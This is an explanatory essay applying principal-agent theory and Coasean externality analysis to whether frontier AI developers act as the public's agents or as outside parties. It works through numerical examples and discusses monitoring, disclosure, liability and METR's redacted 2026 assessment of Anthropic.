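# Agency theory and the relation between the public and private AI developers

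## The principal-agent model and the question it raises about AI companies

Agency theory deals with the problems that arise when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. Economists developed it with employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, in mind. Some writers now apply it to the relation between the public and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. These companies decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it, and their decisions affect people who never bought anything from them. But the public did not hire these companies, which raises the question of whether it is their principal in any useful sense or stands in some other relation to them.

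The best known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Private investors, rather than taxpayers, finance them. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are publicly traded. Anthropic (2026) reported that its initial public offering in November 2026 raised about $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of its stock. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. OpenAI was still privately held in early December, with a valuation target of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Members of the public can now become investors in Anthropic by buying its shares, but this doesn't change the position of people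 who own none.

In November 2025, the CBS programme 60 Minutes asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he answered (Fortune, 2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had not yet passed a law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. An unelected company can still owe the public something, and agency theory offers one account of what it owes.

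### Hidden actions and hidden information

Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, dates the theory to 1973, when the economist Stephen Ross and Mitnick himself, then a doctoral student in political science, independently proposed it at the same university. Mitnick has a stake in this account, though he cites a later review of the field that supports it. Ross treated agency as a problem of pay and asked which contract makes the agent do what the principal wants. Mitnick asked which institutions develop when controlling agents perfectly is not worthwhile. The most cited work, a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, applied the idea to the business firm.

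The model covers many relations. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) mentions an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board. In each of them, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. Carroll (2021) remarks in *Contract Theory* that if all parties were perfectly informed, there would essentially be no incentive problems to solve.

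Economists distinguish two kinds of information gap between principal and agent. Under moral hazard, the principal cannot see the agent's actions and so cannot reward or punish them directly. A patient, for example, cannot tell how carefully a doctor read a scan. Under adverse selection, the agent knows facts about itself or its product that the principal lacks, as a mechanic knows which parts of a car really need replacing. Holmström ran into this kind of problem in his first job, as a 23-year-old planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters sent him to collect data from its factories for a model that would guide investment, and the factory managers wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their own plans funded.

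An AI company can pose both problems at once. Its staff know how much effort went into testing a model and what the tests found. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes the same situation with algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or a job, where the public typically sees the outputs but not the firm's compromises behind them.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists a further difficulty beside these two, non-verifiability. Principal and agent may both see what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court, in which case a contract that depends on it is of little use.

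LaCroix also argues that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. They are not sufficient, at least in the standard model, because an employer who sees everything can write a contract that controls even a thoroughly selfish employee. The claim that they are not necessary needs more care. An agent who shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing out of ignorance, but a bonus won't correct ignorance, and the model below is about cases where a bonus can help.

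### An owner and a manager

In a simple example, a factory has an owner and a manager. It makes a profit of 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad year. The chance of a good year is 50% if the manager does not work hard and 80% if the manager does, but the manager dislikes hard work as much as losing 10. Both the owner and the manager care only about average results. The manager's pay cannot be negative, and the manager would get 0 by walking away (the outside option). The order of events follows Carroll's chapter. The owner proposes a contract, the manager accepts or rejects it and then chooses how hard to work, and the owner pays what the contract promises and keeps the rest.

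Hard work is worth having because it adds 30 to the expected profit and costs 10. If the owner could watch the manager, the contract would simply pay 10 for hard work and nothing for coasting. The owner would net 80 − 10 = 70.

Now suppose the owner cannot observe the manager's effort. Under a flat salary, the manager will make little effort, because the pay is the same either way. The owner therefore has to tie pay to something both of them can observe, which here is the profit. The bonus for a good year, b, has to satisfy two conditions.

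- The participation constraint: the manager must prefer the contract to walking away. On average the manager receives 0.8b and bears a cost of 10, so 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0, and b must be at least 12.5.
- The incentive constraint: the manager must gain by doing what the owner wants. Working hard has to pay at least as well as coasting under the same contract, so 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b. That comes to 0.3b ≥ 10, and b must be at least about 33.3.

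The incentive constraint is much harder to satisfy than the other one. With a bonus of 20, the manager would sign but then coast, since coasting would be worth 10 on average and hard work only 6. So the owner offers 33.3 and pays it in 80% of years, which costs about 26.7 on average. The manager's surplus after effort is about 16.7. The owner nets about 53.3, compared with 70 if effort were visible.

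The difference is the agency cost, which is what the principal loses because the agent has its own aims and the principal cannot fully observe it. *Microeconomics 2* (2012), lecture notes from a course by P. Ray, gives the general formula for this kind of contract. If effort costs E and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the bonus is E/(p₁ − p₀) and the agent's surplus is p₀E/(p₁ − p₀). The manager earns a surplus because good years sometimes come without any effort, and the owner cannot tell luck from work. If success never came by luck, p₀ would be zero and so would the surplus.

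The rule against negative pay also matters because without it, Carroll shows, the owner could in effect sell the factory to the manager, here for 70. The manager would then keep the whole profit, have every reason to work, and break even on average, while the owner would get 70. But in a bad year the manager would lose 70, which most managers can't afford. Even one who could might dislike the gamble. Holmström's version of the model is based on this dislike. Performance pay exposes a cautious agent to risk, and the principal ends up paying for it.

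In this example the manager gains what the owner loses, so nothing is wasted, but that depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose a good year brought 80 instead of 100. Hard work would still add 24 to the expected profit at a cost of 10. But the owner would net only about 37.3 by paying for hard work, compared with 40 by letting the manager not work hard. The owner would therefore choose not to pay for it, and neither of them would get the net gain of 14.

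Jensen and Meckling, as set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), split agency costs into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (giving the principal assurances), and the residual loss that remains after both. Monitoring can be well worth the money even when it is unreliable. In the earlier example with profits of 100, suppose an auditor gives the manager a clean report 90% of the time after hard work and 50% of the time after coasting, regardless of profit. If the owner pays the bonus only for a good year with a clean report, the bonus falls to about 21.3 and the manager's surplus to about 5.3. The owner nets about 64.7 before paying the auditor. The general result, which Holmström calls the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the agent did.

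Strong rewards can do harm when they are tied to a poor measure. Holmström, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on incentive contracts, gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where large bonuses led some managers to sell fake accounts. He concludes that it is typically best to avoid very strong financial incentives inside a firm, and that sometimes pay should not depend on performance at all. This advice is very different from the simple bonus described above.

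### What the model takes for granted

The owner in the example has a good deal of power, and readers can easily overlook how much of it the model assumes.

- The principal chooses the agent. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, builds this into the definition: the principal "appoints" the agent.
- The principal sets the terms. Carroll admits that the take-it-or-leave-it offer is a stark assumption, since real parties often bargain.
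- The principal owns the result and keeps whatever remains after paying the agent.
- The principal can end the relation, or never begin it. In some versions of the model the owner does best by offering no contract at all.

In the model, the principal also knows a surprising amount about the agent. Foss and Stea (2013) point out that in standard analyses of moral hazard, the principal knows the agent's taste for risk perfectly. The principal also knows its own preferences, which matters more when the principal is a large group. Mitnick recalls that Ross spoke of the "ice cream cone problem", in which an agent sent to fetch something for the principal has to choose without knowing what the principal likes. If the principal were the public, its members would want many different things.

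Shareholders fit the list fairly closely. They vote for the directors, who appoint the managers, and they have a claim on whatever is left after the company pays its bills. Dissatisfied shareholders can vote against the board or sell their shares. The public is harder to classify. Through its legislature it can impose terms on an AI company, tax its profits or forbid a product, but it did not choose the company and does not own what the company makes. The dispute is over whether such powers are enough to make the public a principal.

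Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "agent". In law, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to its control (Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*), while economists use the term more loosely. Many people associate the word with a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another's benefit, as a trustee or a company director must. An agent in the economic model need not owe one, as Gailmard (2013) notes in *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*. The factory manager, for example, worked hard only because the bonus made it worthwhile.

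Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. On this view, the shareholders are already established as the principal, and the remaining problem is keeping managers faithful to them.

### Where the public might stand

Suppose the factory has neighbours, and every good year also produces fumes that do them 80 worth of damage, for which nobody pays. This damage is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. If the manager coasts, the expected profit is 50 and the expected damage is 40, which leaves 10 for everyone taken together. If the manager works hard, the expected profit is 80, the effort costs 10 and the expected damage is 64, which leaves 6. The bonus solved the owner's problem but made the group as a whole worse off, because it gave the manager a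 reason to serve the owner's interests and no reason to protect the neighbours.

There are five competing views of the public's relation to a frontier AI developer. In the agency view, the public is a principal and the developer acts on its behalf. A rival view treats the public as an outside party whom the developer could harm, like the factory's neighbours in the example. Under stakeholder theory, the public is among the stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect a company or be affected by it, and managers should take all stakeholders' interests into account. According to the idea of a social license, a company needs the continuing acceptance of the people its activity affects, separately from any legal permit. Public utility regulation would treat AI like water or electricity, as an essential service whose provider must by law serve everyone on fair terms at regulated prices.

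## The case for treating developers as the public's agents

The obvious objection to the agency view is that the public never hired OpenAI or Anthropic. Defenders of the view have four replies, which vary in strength. Some economists define agency so broadly that it doesn't require hiring. Others model the state as the principal of private firms that owe it no loyalty. Companies also get their legal existence from the state, and some AI developers have promised to serve humanity.

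### When one party's choices affect another

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gives a very broad definition. An agent chooses among several actions, and the choice affects the welfare of both the agent and another person, the principal. In the simplest cases, the principal also sets in advance what the agent will receive for each result. Economists often cite Pratt and Zeckhauser's overview, *Principals and Agents* (1985), written for the same volume, for the broad view.

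Arrow's examples include agents whom the principal did not hire. When a driver damages someone else's car, the driver is the agent and the victim is the principal, because the victim can see the damage but not how carefully the driver drove. Arrow admits that this "may seem an odd use of language". In pollution control, society is the principal and the polluter is the agent. By this definition, the factory's neighbours in the earlier example are principals, and so is anyone a badly tested AI model could harm. LaCroix, who writes about AI systems rather than the companies that build them, also allows affected people to count as principals.

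This way of talking makes sense because the same mathematics applies. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, the damages that a court would order play the same role as the fee in an employment contract. Suppose a court makes the factory's owner pay the neighbours 80 for the fumes of each good year. A good year then leaves the owner only 20. Hard work by the manager is now worth only 6 to the owner (30% of 20) and still costs the manager 10, so the owner will stop paying for it. This is better for everyone taken together (a total of 10 rather than 6), and the neighbours don't need to find out how hard the manager is working.

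Ross's definition is narrower than Arrow's, because dependence alone does not make someone an agent. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) describes an agent as someone who "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal, and assumes that the two have agreed on a fee. A driver who hits a stranger's car is not acting on the stranger's behalf, and so is not the stranger's agent under this definition. Ross did have more than business in mind. His examples include "the state and the governed", and Mitnick recalls that he saw agency as a general problem in society. Jensen and Meckling's definition is stricter still and requires a contract.

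The broad definition makes nearly everyone an agent of nearly everyone else. If a driver is the agent of every pedestrian, we learn little from finding that an AI company is the agent of the public. But the definition does offer tools for designing rules when one side cannot see what the other is doing.

### The state as the principal of a private firm

Economists who study regulation have used these tools for decades. In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson modelled a regulator who sets a monopoly's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. The firm knows them and wants only profit. In a later model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, the regulator sees the final costs but can't tell how much of them is due to the firm's technology and how much to its lack of effort.

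For example, a town's residents value full water service at 120 and reduced service at 90. The local water company may have low costs (40 for full service, 25 for reduced) or high costs (70 for full, 45 for reduced). The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, and only the company knows which it has.

A fully informed regulator would buy full service at cost, and the residents would net 80 from a low-cost company and 50 from a high-cost one, or 65 on average. An uninformed regulator can't find out the costs by asking, because a low-cost company would claim to have high costs. Offering 70 for full service ensures that either type of company will provide it, but the residents net only 50, and a low-cost company makes a profit of 30 because the regulator doesn't know its costs.

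The regulator can do a little better by offering a choice of 60 for full service or 45 for reduced service. A high-cost company picks reduced service, since it would lose 10 on full service. A low-cost company makes 20 either way, so it has no reason to pretend to have high costs. If it picks full service, the residents net 60 from a low-cost company and 45 from a high-cost one, which averages 52.5. The regulator accepts worse service from the high-cost company to make lying less profitable for the low-cost one. Arrow explains that the best available schemes typically involve distortions of this kind when the agent has hidden knowledge.

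AI developers have similar secrets. A company knows much better than any regulator how long a proposed safety test would delay a release, and it has a reason to exaggerate the delay.

Much of the owner-and-manager model still applies here. The regulator still proposes terms, the company still knows more than it does, and the participation and incentive constraints still hold. The company doesn't have to care about the residents, because it serves them only as far as the terms make this profitable. This appeals to defenders of the agency view because they don't have to show that Google or OpenAI is loyal to the public.

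Other parts of the model change:

- The regulator did not choose the company. It has to deal with whichever firm already runs the pipes.
- The residents don't own the profits. Baron and Myerson's regulator maximises a weighted sum of what consumers gain and what the firm gains, with a lower weight on the firm, whereas a factory owner counts only the owner's own money.
- The state can use compulsion. An employer can only make offers, but a legislature can demand records, punish false statements and forbid an activity to anyone without a licence.

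An AI developer can also leave more easily than a water company, which can't take its pipes to another town. The developer can release a model in other countries first, move some of its work abroad or keep a model for its own use. If the water company could earn 15 elsewhere, the regulator would have to add 15 to each payment, and the residents' average gain would fall from 52.5 to 37.5.

A developer also has an advantage over the factory manager, who gets nothing after rejecting the contract. Unless a law prevents it, a developer that rejects the state's terms can keep selling its models. A voluntary offer is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless the state pays generously. To get more, the state has to make refusal worse for the developer, for example by requiring it to accept the terms before it can sell in the country. How much the state can then ask depends largely on how much the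 developer wants that market.

This is probably the best argument for the agency view, but it has two weaknesses. First, the principal in these models is the state. The public is represented only by its legislature, which is itself supposed to act for the public and also knows things that voters don't. Second, being an agent in this sense implies very little. Arrow treats income tax as the same kind of problem, because taxpayers know how much they could earn and the government does not, yet few people would conclude that taxpayers work on the government's behalf. The models show that a state can usefully treat a developer as an agent when it writes rules, but not that the developer owed the public anything before the rules existed.

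### The corporate charter

Concession theory would date a developer's obligation to the public from its incorporation. On this theory, a corporation exists only because the state grants it existence for public ends. History partly supports this view. In the early United States, legislatures usually created companies one at a time by special act, often to build a bridge or canal or to run a bank, and they could attach conditions. If AI companies hold a similar grant, the public did in a sense engage them, through the state.

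The standard reply is that incorporation is now open to almost anyone. During the nineteenth century, American states replaced special acts of incorporation with general incorporation laws. Today founders can form a Delaware corporation for any lawful business by filing a short certificate and paying a fee, and no official asks what the public will get out of it. A hairdresser can have the same kind of charter as a frontier developer, so the charter can't explain why the developer in particular should be the public's agent.

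Defenders can answer that the grant is still valuable, however easy it is to get. Incorporation normally gives shareholders limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. If a company does more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest. It seems reasonable for the public to ask for something in return, especially from companies that could do a great deal of damage. But this argument only supports attaching conditions to a privilege. A driving licence also comes with conditions, and it doesn't make drivers agents of the state in any sense narrower than Arrow's.

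The argument is stronger for OpenAI than for its rivals because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, quotes its 2015 certificate of incorporation, under which the organisation does not exist for anyone's private gain and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. It first had to persuade the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were concerned about the charitable mission and had raised the possibility of blocking the change.

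So the state had authority over OpenAI's charter, but that authority came from OpenAI's decision to start as a charity. Alphabet and Meta did not start as charities, so they have no charitable mission for an attorney general to protect.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has also made a more direct commitment, writing in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It explains this as a commitment to use any influence over the deployment of artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. In a 2017 interview quoted by Latsonas, Sam Altman said that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders and wanted to be accountable only to humanity. Anthropic uses more modest language in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), writing that it wants to be "publicly accountable"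 for its decisions.

A public promise can arguably make someone an agent. The law of trusts allows people to declare that they hold property for the benefit of others who never agreed to this and may not know about it. A duty to serve people therefore does not always require their consent. Unlike the careless driver, a company that makes a promise like OpenAI's has also announced that it acts on other people's behalf, which is close to Ross's wording. People may rely on that announcement. An engineer might accept a job because of it, or a legislator might see less need for a new law.

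However, the beneficiaries of a trust are not quite principals, because they can insist that the trustee serve their interests but usually can't give the trustee orders. OpenAI's promise likewise gave the public no vote, no right to see test results and no power to dismiss anyone. The company wrote the promise and decides what it requires in each case.

The breadth of the promise makes this worse. Some people would benefit from having a new model sooner, and others would be safer if OpenAI tested it for another six months. OpenAI could defend either decision as a service to humanity. Latsonas doubts that such a broad duty can constrain the company at all, whether or not a court would enforce it. The promise also can't bind Google or Meta, however seriously OpenAI takes it.

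Narrower promises come closer to creating a working relation between developers and the public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger independent third-party assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Outsiders can check whether a company has let an evaluator in, but not whether it has fulfilled a duty to humanity.

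### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agency theory is most useful for explaining what outsiders can and cannot learn about a developer. One example is how quickly AI is speeding up the development of better AI. This affects how much time there will be to test new models and pass laws about them, but most of the relevant data are inside the companies.

In the late summer and autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied from inside Anthropic how fast the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of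 its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

The public received this conclusion without most of the evidence for it. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. In October, it had said that some safety information could also help malicious actors, and that it was giving evaluators deep access because it could not publish everything.

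In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but readers of the public version could not see how unsure Anthropic was.

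METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Economists would call this hidden information. METR's role is like that of the auditor in the factory example, except that the factory's auditor reported directly to the owner, whereas Anthropic could edit METR's report before the public saw it.

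Rivals could learn from Anthropic's data whether the data were reassuring or alarming, so a redaction is not in itself evidence of bad news. Economists' standard argument for treating silence as bad news assumes that companies lose nothing by publishing. Under that assumption, companies with good news will publish it, and readers will assume the worst about those that don't. Companies with middling news then have a reason to publish as well, and then so do companies with slightly worse news. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing.

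The public also might not want everything published. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has a reason to keep Anthropic's methods away from its competitors. A factory owner can read a confidential report privately, but the public can't, so it needs someone to read the report on its behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version and endorses a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

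If the public relies on a trusted reader, it has to judge that reader. Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made the related argument that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Auditors work best when there are standardised claims to check, and AI companies don't yet make claims about risk in that form. If Cotra is right, confidential access can tell the public what a few experts think, but it is a poor way to build a science that other experts can correct.

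### Monitoring, disclosure and penalties

Someone who accepts the agency view would first change who controls monitoring. Anthropic chose its evaluators and decided what to redact. A principal would normally want to make both decisions itself, so a public body would appoint the evaluators and rule on the company's requests for redactions.

Repeated monitoring is more useful than a single inspection. Arrow describes a result by the economist Roy Radner for cases in which each outcome depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. The principal keeps a running total of the outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if it ever falls too far below what proper effort would produce. With a well-chosen limit, an honest agent will rarely trigger the penalty but a persistent shirker eventually will, because luck evens out over time. Regulators could use this idea for frequent, minor failures,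 such as a model giving dangerous instructions, but not for a catastrophe that might happen only once.

Arrow also notes that a principal with many agents can compare them when the same uncertainty affects them all. If every developer's models did badly on a new safety test, the test might just be hard, but if only one developer's did, the others would have shown that better results were possible. This comparison requires developers to run the same tests and publish the results in the same form, so the agency view supports standardised disclosure. Disclosure also lets outsiders examine a company's reasoning as well as its conclusions. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that a survey on how people used the model had too small a sample and too coarse questions to reveal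 much about overall risk.

Penalties are harder to get right. Arrow reports that if the party who might cause harm is indifferent to risk, the efficient rule is strict liability, under which that party pays for the damage however careful it was. If the party dislikes risk, a suitable negligence rule does better, because a careful company doesn't pay for bad luck. But applying a negligence rule requires knowing how careful the company was, which brings back the need for monitoring.

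Neither rule works well when the possible damage exceeds the company's wealth. Suppose an AI accident could do $5 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $10 billion would cut its probability by half a percentage point. The precaution is worth $25 billion to society. But a developer worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves its shareholders at most $8.75 billion, and they would do better to skip it. For the largest risks, penalties therefore have to apply before any harm occurs, for example when a developer skips a test or conceals a result. Rewards can depend on the same conduct, so developers with good records might get faster approval. Holmström's warning about strong incentives and poor measures applies here too, since a company rewarded for passing a test has a reason to train its models for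 the test.

Arrow doubted that money alone could solve this problem even in ordinary cases. Patients and doctors fit the agency model almost perfectly, yet doctors' fees don't depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice suits cover only some of the failures. For the rest, patients depend on the ethics doctors learn in training, on formal punishments and on reputation.

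## The case for treating the public as an outside party

Arrow's definition makes society the principal of every polluter. Lawyers and many economists define agency much more strictly, and under their definitions a polluter does not work for the people who breathe its smoke. Someone who applies these stricter definitions to AI companies would treat the public as an outside party, like the factory's neighbours in the earlier example, but can still hold that the companies have a duty not to wrong it.

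### What the strict definitions require

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines agency as a contract in which principals engage someone to perform a service for them and give that person some of their power to decide. Shareholders and managers fit this definition well, because the shareholders put up the money and let the managers decide how to spend it.

Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a meeting point of contracts among investors, workers, suppliers and customers. They consider it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, because a firm, like the wheat market, is not a person. On this view, people who use a chatbot have a contract with its developer because they accepted its terms of service. The contract gives them a customer's claims, for example if the product doesn't work as promised, but it doesn't make them principals with authority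 over the developer. People who have never used the chatbot don't have this contract.

The standard legal definition of agency in the United States comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law. Agency arises when one person shows a willingness to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. The law then treats the agent as a fiduciary. The two usually don't need a contract, so in this respect the definition is looser than Jensen and Meckling's. But DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that agency doesn't exist if any of its elements is missing.

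A legal agent can also commit the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025) include in their definition the agent's power to affect the principal's legal relations. If an agent with authority to buy a house signs the contract, the principal owes the price. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, adds that the law can treat a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the knowledge is relevant to the agent's duties. If these rules applied to AI companies, the public would owe the rent on OpenAI's data centres, and a court could treat ordinary people as knowing the results of the company's unpublished tests. Nobody who calls developers the public's agents wants this, so they must mean something weaker than legal agency.

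### Testing the public's claim

Appointment is the easiest element to check. Founders and investors set up the AI companies, and boards of directors choose the chief executives. The public had no part in either.

Agency requires consent from both sides. The public has never agreed to let OpenAI or Google represent it, and using their products doesn't count as agreeing. Among the companies, OpenAI has come closest to consenting, because its charter announces a fiduciary duty to humanity. But according to DeMott, what people call a relationship doesn't settle what it is. Courts look at how it works. A company that has agreed to act for someone under that person's control has an agent's duties even if it denies being an agent, and using the word "fiduciary" isn't enough to create an agency.

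Control therefore matters a great deal. A principal can give new instructions during the work, and the agent has to follow them as the principal would reasonably want. The public can't instruct Anthropic to spend the next month on safety tests. A legislature can require the tests by law, but such a law sets limits on a business that otherwise runs itself. Hygiene rules likewise don't make a restaurant the health inspector's agent.

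The United States Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). California's voters had approved a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage. A federal court struck it down, and the state's elected officials declined to defend it. The private citizens who had sponsored the measure tried to appeal, arguing in part that they were agents of California's people. The Court found that the basic features of agency were missing, because the sponsors owed the people no fiduciary duty and "answer[ed] to no one" about which arguments to make. It held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the appeal.

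The decision is controversial, and Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that the majority had misunderstood how voter initiatives work. But the sponsors had a better claim to act for the public than any AI company has, because millions of people had voted for their measure and California's supreme court had accepted their right to defend it. If that did not entitle them to act for the public, a company's statement that it works for humanity can hardly entitle it to do so.

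An agent with delegated authority decides something the principal had the power to decide. The public never owned the chips or employed the engineers, so a company that trains a model is using its own resources and its own freedom to do business. Companies may owe something to the millions of people who wrote the text their models learned from, but taking material without asking is not delegation. A writer who objects is complaining as an outsider whose property someone else used.

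The last element is the right to dismiss. A principal can end an agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract. When shareholders vote to replace the management, the company carries on. Members of the public can stop using a model, and a state can ban it, but neither step lets them give the job to somebody they prefer.

### What a neighbour can expect

A developer that cuts its safety testing is, in the agency view, neglecting a job it has for the public. Under the outside-party view, the developer is doing its actual job, which is to earn money for its owners, and the problem is an externality because some of the resulting harm falls on other people.

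Although Arrow used the same mathematics for employees and polluters, whether the public is a principal or an outside party affects what a developer owes it. An agent must advance its principal's interests, while a neighbour can insist only on freedom from wrongful harm.

The difference is clearest when there is a gain to share. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the rest. This breaks the duty of loyalty, because everything the agent does in that role has to benefit the principal. A shopkeeper who buys widgets for $9,000 and sells them for $10,000 has done nothing wrong, because he doesn't owe the customer that duty.

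People have gone to court over this distinction. The travel site Priceline let customers bid for hotel rooms and accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less. It kept the extra money on top of its stated fee, without telling the customers. Some of them sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and so had no right to the money. They lost because the appeals court found no agency relationship.

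Suppose an AI company has enough spare computing power for one of two projects. An advertising tool would earn it $3 billion. A tool for detecting disease would earn $1 billion and would also bring patients $10 billion worth of better health that the company couldn't charge for. Neither project harms anyone. An agent of the public would have to build the disease tool unless it had a very good reason not to. If the public is an outside party, the company can build the advertising tool without giving anyone grounds for complaint. An economist would still regret the choice, because a benefit the company isn't paid for is an externality too. The usual remedy is for the state to pay the company at least $2 billion to build the disease tool instead.

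But agency is sometimes the less demanding standard. An agent of the public as a whole could reasonably accept harm to a few people for a large gain to everyone else. Those few have a stronger position as neighbours, because each can complain about the harm done to them personally. Even so, they can't complain about every harm. As one judge remarked, "without smoke, Pittsburgh would have remained a very pretty village." American courts ask whether the conduct was unreasonable, given how useful it was and how much damage it did.

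Some losses don't count as externalities in the relevant sense. Suppose a translator's clients switch to an AI system that saves them $55,000 a year, and the translator has to take a job that pays $20,000 less. Economists don't treat this as a market failure, because the clients gain more than the translator loses and the loss comes from ordinary competition. An agent of the public would still have to weigh the translator's loss. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, this may be the most important difference between the two views.

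### Who holds the right

What a neighbour can expect also depends on the neighbour's rights. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) begins with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Coase objects to the usual question of how to restrain the factory, because protecting the neighbours would harm the factory and its customers. The problem is reciprocal, since someone has to decide whether the factory may harm the neighbours or the neighbours may harm the factory, and Coase argues for avoiding the more serious harm.

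He gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, adding the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep the steer away, so he gives up that $3 by adding it. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd will be the same size. This holds as long as the two can bargain freely and at no cost.

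The earlier factory example gives the same result. When the owner pays the bonus for hard work, the fumes do 64 worth of damage to the neighbours on average. With a flat salary, the manager would coast and the damage would fall to 40, so the neighbours would pay up to 24 for the change. The change would cost the owner and the manager 20 between them, so a payment of 22 could leave everyone better off. If the neighbours instead have a right to compensation, the owner chooses the flat salary and pays them 40 on average. The manager coasts in both cases, but the neighbours lose nothing overall with a right to compensation and lose 62 without it (the remaining damage of 40 plus the payment of 22).

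The neighbours would do even better with a right to forbid the fumes. The factory earns 50 on average when the manager coasts, so the owner would pay up to 50 for permission to run it. The neighbours would accept anything above 40, which is the damage they suffer. At a price of 45, they would get 5 more than their damage, and so share in the factory's gains without being anyone's principal.

This weakens the contrast between the two baselines. An outside party who can only claim damages gets no share in the gains, but one who can refuse permission may get a large share. AI developers can now usually release a model without asking the people it might harm, who have to seek compensation afterwards. Coase treats the right to do something harmful as a factor of production, like land or fertiliser. By that reasoning, the right to expose other people to risk is one of an AI company's inputs, like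 its chips, and the company mostly gets it free.

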